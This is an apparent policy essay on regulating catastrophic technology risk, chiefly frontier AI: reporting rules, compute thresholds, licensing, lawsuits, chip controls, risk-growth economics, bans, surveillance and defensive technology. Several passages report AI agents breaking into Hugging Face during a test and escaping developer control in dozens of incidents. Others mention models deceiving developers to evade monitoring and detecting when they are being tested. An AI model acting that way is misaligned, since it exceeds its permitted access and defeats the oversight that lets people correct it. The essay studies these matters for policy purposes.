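California's definition of a critical incident is poorly suited to the law's aim of giving early warning. For most types of incident, a developer has to report only if somebody has died or been hurt, or if the catastrophic harm has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but even this does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, nobody was hurt, so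 lawyers could argue about whether California's law required a report. The law should cover more near misses.

Both state laws also require the harm to come from a single incident, so they leave out gradual harm, such as the damage from CFCs. The European definition can include gradual harm, but companies find it harder to tell what it covers.

### Enforcement in Europe

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over AI models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine its developer (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Euronews, 2026) said the change made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. Days before the powers took effect, however, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday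 with a 36-person team*, 2026).

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Until then, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, had found the office's approach very cooperative (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, wanted the office to be more active. He complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help its small staff decide what to investigate.

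### Computation as a stand-in for danger

Developers can estimate the computation that training will take before they start. A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from text divided into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to improve the parameters takes about four more. The European Commission (2025) therefore gives this estimate in its guidelines:

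training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵ operations,

which puts it right at the European threshold. A model with a little over three times as many parameters, trained on a little over three times as much text, would reach the American one. The formula works for models that use every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only some of them at a time and need less computation.

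The threshold is approximate because the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations may have used almost 1.2 × 10²⁵. Developers must count the computation they use to generate private training data, even data they throw away. They do not have to count safety tests, failed experiments or the training of a larger model from which a smaller one learns. A small model can therefore gain abilities from one trained with far more computation and stay below the threshold.

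Better training methods weaken the measure further. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. If that trend continued, by December 2026 developers could match a 10²⁵-operation model from 2024 with about

10²⁵ / 2^(28/8) ≈ 9 × 10²³ operations.

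That is less than a tenth of the threshold. The Commission has to update the threshold when better methods or hardware make it necessary, but whether to raise or lower it depends on what regulators are worried about. If a model that can help make a pathogen stays dangerous after better models appear, they should lower the threshold and accept that it will cover many more developers. If the main danger comes from abilities nobody has seen before, they should raise it as the best models improve. California's legislators chose to keep their law focused on the most advanced models, while acknowledging that less advanced ones might later need a law of their own.

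Developers also improve models after initial training. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes growing gains from refining models for particular tasks and from letting them use more computation to work through a problem before answering. The European and American thresholds include the computation used for refinement but not the computation used to answer. A user with enough chips can therefore get much better results from a model without changing its legal status.

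The Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy", as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes. But developers know the figure early, and inspectors can check it against records of chips and electricity. Direct tests of dangerous abilities come later, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at detecting when they are being tested. Training computation is useful for deciding which models to examine closely, but a low figure is not good evidence that a model is safe.

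### The perplexity proposal

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits based on what models can do. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that AI companies would agree on how far their models may exceed human ability, and would pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity* as the yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

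perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. A company that finds a more efficient way to train a model can stay below a limit on computation, but the model's lower perplexity would still show the improvement.

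Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This training rewards a model for completing tasks, and could make it much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. The objection is serious because so much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit would need tests of particular dangerous skills alongside it.

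### A licence in practice

The United States has no federal law like California's. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

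Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. A company that has seen the government take a rival's product off the market for 19 days has good reason to treat a voluntary review as compulsory. But the record so far is only one withdrawal and one request, and an ordinary licensing system also has published standards and a way to appeal. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. Companies therefore face much of the burden of a licence without knowing what they must do to get one, and the public cannot tell whether the reviews make models safer.

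The federal government could also weaken the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. California's law does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Company thresholds and Anthropic's delay

AI companies wrote many of the detailed safety rules that apply to them. In a typical framework, a company names a dangerous ability and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

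Anthropic, for example, has a lower threshold for models that can help with known biological or chemical weapons and a higher one for models that can help with novel ones. It treated its Claude Opus 5.5 model as having reached the lower threshold, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that the tests used for such judgments would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

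California has made these promises partly enforceable by allowing the state to fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. But the company chooses the thresholds in that framework, and it can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that makes strict promises therefore runs a greater risk of being fined than one that makes vague promises.

Outside reviewers can check a company's judgement but not overrule it. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July. However, METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities. It found Anthropic's report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

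In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

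The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario in Gan's models, expects the six-week training delay to have little direct effect. Its *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. The delay may matter more as a precedent, since it shows that a leading company can stop a large training run without waiting for its rivals.

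### Lawsuits over speed and over slowing down

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, using state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances that are not specific to AI. The California Attorney General's Office says that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments, which is a complaint about an externality (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). A company spokesperson replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company has found (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*,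 2026).

The state is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A court could count many more violations if it treated each misled customer separately. The state's more important demands are that OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the old ones. If the state wins, a judge could impose safety rules that no legislature has passed, but only on OpenAI and only after an incident.

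On 12 November, non-profit groups including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The groups cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. These warnings are evidence that the companies knew of a danger, but the groups would still have to show that developing the models is an unfair business practice.

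In September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slower AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

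Competition law normally stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, because customers then pay more for less. The same rule makes it risky for AI companies to agree on a pause or on OpenAI's proposed limits. A company that pauses alone, as Anthropic did, avoids this legal risk but may lose ground to its rivals. If a government sets the limit, every company can obey it without making a deal with the others. This is a good argument for public rules even where companies are willing to cooperate.

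### Chips as a control point

Any limit on training requires somebody to know who is doing it. The Commission's guidelines also show how to estimate computation from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, a developer who wanted to reach the American threshold in 100 days would need

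10²⁶ / (0.5 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 23,000 chips.

At around $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $700 million and draw 16 megawatts, as much as a small town. Few organisations can afford such an operation, and it is hard to hide. In the research that Gan reviews, chip monitoring could verify rules on large training runs, and cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is much harder to tell whether the work is meant to make AI safer or more capable, so inspectors could enforce a cap on training more easily than a promise to devote a certain share of computation to safety.

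Controlling chips is less effective than controlling plutonium. Factories make millions of chips for ordinary business, and better training methods keep reducing the number needed to give an AI system a particular ability. Limits on chips can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability but probably cannot prevent it.

American export controls show both the value and the limits of this approach. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips into China in 2024. The middle estimate of 140,000 would be enough for six training runs of the size above, if one developer could gather the chips in one place. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow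 sales of the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Governments can quickly loosen such controls when they want the revenue, and they cannot easily get the chips back.

Chinese companies can also save computation through *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six of them of doing this on an industrial scale. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Chip controls do not stop distillation, because it requires only access to the stronger model's answers.

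### International agreement

No treaty limits how powerful an AI model may be. Governments have held AI summits since 2023, when they met at Bletchley Park in England, but these have produced declarations and voluntary promises. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies, including one from China, promised to publish safety frameworks. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in 2025.

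The summits also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which gives governments a shared account of the evidence but makes no policy recommendations. It lists China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated expert advisers. The two countries do discuss AI, and in talks in July 2026, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

An agreement between them would probably have to start with large training runs, because those are the easiest to detect from outside. Nuclear inspectors had a similar advantage, since they could count and weigh the material that mattered. But they had decades to develop their methods, and the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stayed at roughly the same few kilograms. If the trend that Ho and colleagues found continues, the computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance will halve every eight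 months, so a fixed limit on training computation would allow increasingly capable models. An AI treaty would therefore need a way to revise its limits far faster than governments usually renegotiate treaties.

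## What regulation costs and whether defence can replace it

Rules that prevent disasters can also delay useful technologies. A reactor accident makes news around the world, but when a company decides not to build a reactor, nobody can identify the people who die from coal smoke as a result. Regulators who count only accidents will therefore tend to be too strict. Rules can also give governments too much power. Better protection might avoid some of these harms, since a city that limits how far fires spread does not have to ban matches.

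### The lives that nuclear power saved

In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009 and caused about 4,900. They assumed that fossil fuels, almost entirely coal, would otherwise have generated the same electricity. They then multiplied that amount of electricity by the number of deaths those fuels cause per unit, mostly through air pollution.

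The result depends heavily on the replacement fuel. In the paper's data, gas kills about a tenth as many people per unit of electricity as coal. If gas had replaced every reactor, nuclear power would have saved fewer than 200,000 lives, which is still around 40 times the number it killed.

These figures measure the benefit of the reactors that companies built. The harm from regulation depends on how many more they would have built under lighter rules. If lighter rules would have led to 50% more nuclear power, the same method implies that another 920,000 lives would have been saved. If the rules did not affect how much companies built, regulation caused no deaths in this way.

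People disagree about how much regulation raised the cost of reactors. American plants finished in the 1980s cost several times as much as those from around 1970, even after adjusting for inflation. Critics of the regulators blame rules that changed during construction, particularly after the Three Mile Island accident, and forced builders to redo finished work. But South Korea also had a nuclear regulator, and reactor costs there fell as the country built the same designs repeatedly. In 2020 a team led from MIT found that costs such as engineering and supervision made up more than half of the American increase between 1976 and 1987. Regulation could explain part of that, because stricter rules also require more engineering and supervision.

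Two reactors completed in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate, partly because of poor planning and the bankruptcy of their designer. Both sides of the debate over regulation can agree that a strict rule costs less if builders know about it before they start.

Nuclear power is a warning about excessive caution towards local accidents. It says less about technologies that could devastate the whole world.

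### Whether faster science is worth the danger

Matt Clancy, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, tries to make this comparison for science as a whole in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024). He starts with the higher incomes and better health that science brings. He estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

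Clancy weighs these benefits against the danger of engineered pandemics. He assumes that the yearly risk will jump once biology reaches a certain stage, and that faster science brings forward both that stage and the benefits. He leaves out AI because companies, not universities, are driving its progress.

His estimates of the danger come from the 2022 forecasting tournament. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that by 2100 an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. The median specialist gave 10.25%. If civilization survives every pandemic, the benefits of science are larger as long as the added deaths stay below roughly 0.15% of the population a year, or

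0.0015 × 8.2 billion ≈ 12 million deaths a year.

That is more than one and a half times the yearly toll of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, repeated every year. Both groups' forecasts were well below it.

The result is much less clear once Clancy includes the end of civilization. He calculates that the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. With the specialists' figure, one version of his model favours faster science only if the future is worth less than 100 years of the world's current welfare. With a risk 140 times lower, the limit would rise to roughly

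100 × 140 = 14,000 years.

Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but nobody can yet check which group is right, or measure what the future is worth.

A regulator can slow some research without slowing the rest of science. Suppose 1% of biology experiments create most of the danger. If those experiments are as useful as the others, banning them would lose about 1% of the benefits. The case for a ban can therefore be strong even if science as a whole should go faster.

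### How much risk growth can justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. The economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but has a yearly chance *δ* of killing everyone. People should keep using it until

value of a year of life / a year's consumption = *g* / *δ*.

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, which is about 6 times a year's consumption of about $40,000. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the ratio of growth to risk is 10, so the AI is worth using at first. As people get richer, another year of life becomes worth more compared with extra consumption. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption.

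How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Suppose first that doubling people's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. The left side is then 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when

*c* = e⁴ ≈ 55,

which takes 40 years. Over that time the chance of extinction adds up to 1 − e^(−0.4) ≈ 33%.

If doubling consumption instead cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, as Weitzman usually assumed, the left side becomes 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. People should then stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side is 5, and people should never start under either assumption.

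Jones also considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or brings lasting benefits. The table shows the largest risk of extinction that would be worth taking.

| What AI brings if all goes well | Doubling consumption halves the value of a dollar | Cuts it to a quarter | Cuts it to an eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% yearly growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
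| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

In the last two columns, unlimited wealth is barely better than fast growth, because there is a limit to how much money can improve a life. Longer lives have no such limit. If people value all years equally, a 50% chance of living 200 years is as good as living 100 for certain.

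The conclusion that such large risks are acceptable depends on some debatable assumptions. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would consider the first worse, because humanity can recover from losing 10% of its population. He also acknowledges leaving out the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. If AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, a year's delay means that an additional 0.5% of the population dies. Ignoring lost consumption, the delay is worthwhile in Jones's own terms if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point.

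### Why faster growth might make the world safer

Jones assumes that people who give up the risky technology face no other risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, instead assume that the world is already dangerous and would remain so even if technology stopped advancing.

Suppose that the world needs 100 years of progress at today's speed to reach safety, and has a 0.5% chance of destroying itself in each year before then. Its chance of survival is

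0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61%.

If progress were twice as fast, the dangerous period would last 50 years, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would rise to about 78%. If progress stopped halfway, the risk would continue every year until a catastrophe happened. If technology never becomes safe, a catastrophe is eventually certain, however fast progress is.

Greater wealth could also lower the risk because, as in Jones's model, richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the yearly risk can therefore rise and then fall as a society grows richer, even if every new technology is more dangerous than the last. They call this an *existential risk Kuznets curve*, after a similar theory about pollution. Some evidence suggests that rich countries behave this way. As Clancy notes, health has taken a growing share of research and spending, and American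 companies' costs of meeting safety and environmental rules have risen sharply since 1970. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

The conclusion depends on several conditions. One is that the risk comes from having a technology, as with nuclear arsenals. If it comes from a series of dangerous experiments, doing them sooner does not reduce the total risk, and rushing may make each one more dangerous.

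Protection also has to speed up when technology does. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the yearly risk is the danger from technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks over time *t* in proportion to 1/*t*², however fast technology advances. If the danger grows like *t*^0.5, the yearly risks add up to a finite total, and the world may survive. If technology accelerates so that the danger grows like *t*^1.5, the total has no limit and catastrophe is certain. AI may be a case like this, because research is accelerating while parliaments pass laws no faster than before.

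The wealth effect also requires governments to respond sensibly. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, one reader objects that countries, however rich, may pay for dangerous weapons because they fear conquest. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise accepts that a lack of coordination could prevent the turn towards safety.

Faster overall growth is therefore compatible with strict rules for particular technologies. In the second model, the risk falls because of such rules. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may do more good than changing the speed of all research.

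### Von Neumann's case against bans

Von Neumann called banning particular technologies a "pseudosolution" for three reasons. First, useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate. Governments had tried to keep military science secret, and he thought each attempt had gained them perhaps five years. Second, a ban would have to cover the whole world, because any country that broke it would gain an advantage over the rest. An authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if countries had already settled their conflicts. Third, and most important in his view, industrial civilization would never accept such restraint unless the disasters had already happened.

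Several bans since then have held better than he expected. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, compares them with bans that failed.

| Restriction | Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Laser weapons designed to blind people, banned by treaty in 1995 | Mostly held, though armies have developed lasers that dazzle | Few armies wanted them |
| Human reproductive cloning, banned in most countries | Held so far | Very little demand |
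| Nuclear weapons | Nine countries have them | The material is hard to make, and countries put pressure on one another |
| American export limits on strong encryption in the 1990s | Failed | Anyone could copy the code |
| Recreational drugs | Failed to stop widespread use | Strong demand, and small laboratories can make them |

Sandberg finds that bans work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, or one authority can decide and enforce. None of the bans he studied was completely effective. Bans affect research and business more than illegal use, because scientists want funding and companies fear lawsuits, while criminals are already breaking the law.

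Banning a broad field such as chemistry or computing would block good uses along with bad ones, and this remains a strong objection to such bans. The objection is weaker against a ban on one product or machine. Governments banned CFCs without banning refrigeration, and they can forbid building mirror bacteria while still allowing most research on mirror molecules. Secrecy has also sometimes lasted longer than von Neumann thought. Since 1952, American law has let the government keep patents secret for national security, and Sandberg reports that this secrecy reduced later inventions based on those patents, even after it ended.

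Von Neumann was right that a ban by one country is seldom enough, but the Montreal Protocol showed that trade penalties can enforce a worldwide ban without a world government. His third reason now looks the weakest, because countries banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in battle. But most of the successful bans covered things that few people wanted or that had good substitutes, so they are poor evidence that countries would give up a technology they expected to bring great wealth or military power.

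Bans can also protect established producers rather than the public. Canada prohibited margarine for most of the period from 1886 to 1949, largely because dairy farmers lobbied for it. A company that sells an older product has an incentive to describe a new competitor as dangerous, so regulators should ask who would profit from a ban.

Von Neumann's answer was a long series of "small, correct decisions" and an end to war as a tool of policy. Licences, tests and inspections fit the idea of small, correct decisions better than a ban or no rules at all.

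### Surveillance and world government

The vulnerable world hypothesis could be true because a future weapon needs only common materials and a simple recipe. Regulators would then have no factory or supplier to inspect or control. Bostrom argues that governments would have to watch everyone closely enough to stop an attack while somebody was preparing it.

He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious and can send the police. If it cost $140 per person each year, it would now cost

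8.2 billion × $140 ≈ $1.1 trillion a year,

or about 1% of world output. Every country would have to take part, since a germ released in one could kill people in all the others. Bostrom therefore concludes that some dangers would also require a global authority able to compel countries to cooperate. Such an authority would also be needed to stop governments from using the weapons themselves, because watching citizens does nothing to prevent a war.

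Governments that wait for the danger to appear might act too late, because a scientific paper could reveal how to cause such harm tomorrow, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. They could build one in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but Bostrom warns that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for the first ruler who wanted to use it. Surveillance could help despots prevent rebellion, and it could make people afraid to say or do anything unusual. If the wrong group captured a world government, no other country would be left to show that a better system was possible.

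Bostrom offers one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and says the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not claim that their benefits outweigh these dangers.

Even if the system worked as intended, it could do enormous harm to innocent people. Bostrom suggests that after several cities had been destroyed, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, that ratio would mean about 820,000 innocent prisoners.

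A state with so much power could itself cause a catastrophe. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, caused the deaths of about a fifth of its people. A world government that did the same would kill about 1.6 billion people, well above Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The killing in Cambodia ended when Vietnam invaded, but a world government would have no neighbours to invade it. Its rulers would also have reasons to develop dangerous weapons to stay in power, and to suppress inventions that might help their opponents. They would not necessarily use their greater power well, since many governments that could tax pollution subsidize fuel instead.

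This objection is very strong against total surveillance to stop a weapon that may never exist. It would be weaker if somebody had already found such a weapon, because the alternative could then be the near-certain destruction of civilization. It hardly applies to narrow inspections. The IAEA has checked nuclear material for decades without gaining power over anyone's private life. Bostrom himself suggests starting with such narrow measures, including tracking laboratory equipment.

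### Surveillance with built-in limits

Nielsen asks whether "provably beneficial surveillance" could detect catastrophic threats while protecting people's liberties at least as well as they are protected today. The limits on such a system would rest on mathematical proofs where possible and on very strong practical safeguards elsewhere, so that citizens would not have to trust the people in charge. He finds it encouraging that most existing surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, because that leaves obvious room to improve them.

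Bostrom describes one possible safeguard, a system that operates only if several independent bodies agree. Suppose that five bodies each hold part of a digital key, and any three parts unlock a recording. If each body has a 10% chance of being corrupt, and they are independent, the chance that at least three are corrupt is

(10 × 0.1³ × 0.9²) + (5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9) + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

One body holding the whole key would have a 10% chance. But a dictator who took over the country could replace all five bodies at once. The calculation is least reliable in that case, which is also the one that matters most.

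Narrower versions already exist. SecureDNA, a non-profit, uses cryptography to check DNA orders for dangerous sequences without finding out what else a customer has ordered. This works because it checks orders against a known list of sequences. Nobody has such a list for every way to commit mass murder, and Nielsen does not offer a design for the general case.

### Building the protection first

If nobody can safely watch everyone, another approach is to make attacks and accidents less harmful. *Differential technology development* means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom points out that this can help even if people eventually invent everything possible, because the order still matters. For example, Sandberg notes that if vaccines had come before long sea voyages, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

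Protection can take several forms. Since the 1960s, coded locks have made it harder to use a stolen American nuclear weapon. Seat belts leave the car unchanged but make crashes less deadly. Solar power can replace coal altogether. Sandberg gives a rule of thumb that the price of solar panels falls by 20% each time total production doubles. Ten doublings would then leave it at

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

of where it started. Early subsidies can therefore make a safer technology cheap enough to win without a ban on its rival.

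Encryption may become the clearest success for defence. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA encryption. In 2024, before anyone had built one, the US government published standards for encryption methods designed to resist such a computer. Organisations still have to install the new methods, which will take years.

Another advantage of protective projects is that they do not need everybody's agreement. If 20 funders each independently have a 10% chance of backing a useful project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%. Dangerous projects are hard to stop for the same reason, since each needs only one careless funder.

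It is hard to predict which technologies will protect people. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers used it to design stealth aircraft. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger or benefit is part of what defines the technology. A bomb that releases nuclear energy will obviously be more destructive than one that burns chemicals, and an air filter is unlikely to start a pandemic.

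Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a broader version in 2023 called *d/acc*, or defensive acceleration. He wants faster progress in technologies that help people protect themselves without a powerful central authority, such as clean indoor air, secure software and better tools for checking facts. This would avoid much of the danger of Bostrom's surveillance, but Buterin does not think it would always be enough. In 2025 he suggested making AI developers and users legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's AI computing power by 90% or more for a year or two in an emergency.

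Markets supply too little protection of this kind. Nielsen observes that neither Bostrom nor Buterin explains how to align the market with differential technology development.

### Fire safety as a model

Fire shows how well defence can work against a danger that anyone can cause. A city fire spreads much like a disease and dies out if each burning building ignites fewer than one other on average. After the Great Fire of 1666 destroyed about 13,000 houses, London required new ones to have walls of brick or stone. Wider streets, fire engines and hydrants later helped keep fires small.

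Protection against fire has continued to improve, although nobody needs a licence to buy matches. Fires killed about 29 Americans per million in 1980 and 11 per million in 2023, as smoke alarms spread and fewer people smoked.

But fire safety depends on regulation. Governments require alarms, exits and fire-resistant materials because a landlord who saves money on them endangers tenants and neighbours. In 2017, 72 people died in London's Grenfell Tower after flames spread up cladding that should not have been on the building. Fire protection is also expensive. By one estimate, the United States spent $273 billion on it in 2014, about five times what it lost to fires. The losses would have been far higher without that spending, so the comparison does not show that it was excessive.

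Fire safety also developed over centuries, through fires that destroyed one city at a time. Most of any similar protection against an engineered pandemic would have to be built before the first one.

### When defence can keep up

Defence works best when it stops harm from spreading. If a respiratory disease has a reproduction number of 2, filters that prevent 40% of infections and masks that prevent 20% of the rest would reduce it to

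2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96,

so the outbreak would shrink. These measures do not depend on which germ is spreading, which removes much of an attacker's advantage in being able to switch to a new one. They would not be enough against a disease as contagious as measles, with a reproduction number of about 15, although they would slow it down. Nor would they protect crops or wild animals from mirror bacteria.

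Defence is much harder when it has to stop every attack. If a system stops 99% of attempts, the chance that it stops all of 100 attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. This problem is especially severe for missile defence, because each warhead that gets through can destroy a city. An attacker can often add warheads or decoys for less than it costs to intercept them. A partly effective defence could even make war more likely, because it would make striking first more tempting. Even if it could not stop a full attack, it could stop the few missiles that an enemy had left after a first strike.

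Better technology can help attackers first and defenders later. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this pattern in 2019. As an illustration, suppose that a program has 1,000 security flaws, and that attackers and defenders each find a share *p* of them independently. Attackers can use the flaws that they find and the defenders miss:

1,000 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

If a program has 1,000 flaws and attackers and defenders each independently find 10% of them, attackers can use about 90 that defenders missed. If better tools help each side find half the flaws, that number rises to 250, but if each side finds 99%, it falls to about 10. AI that finds flaws could therefore make software less secure at first and much more secure later. This calculation assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find, but the Slammer worm showed that they often do not.

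Protection can also limit the damage after an attack succeeds. In the Rutgers study of nuclear war, closed borders greatly worsened the famine, so food reserves and agreements to keep trading could save many people. These measures would also help after a volcanic eruption or a crop disease. They would not prevent deaths caused directly by the bombs, so they cannot replace controls on the weapons.
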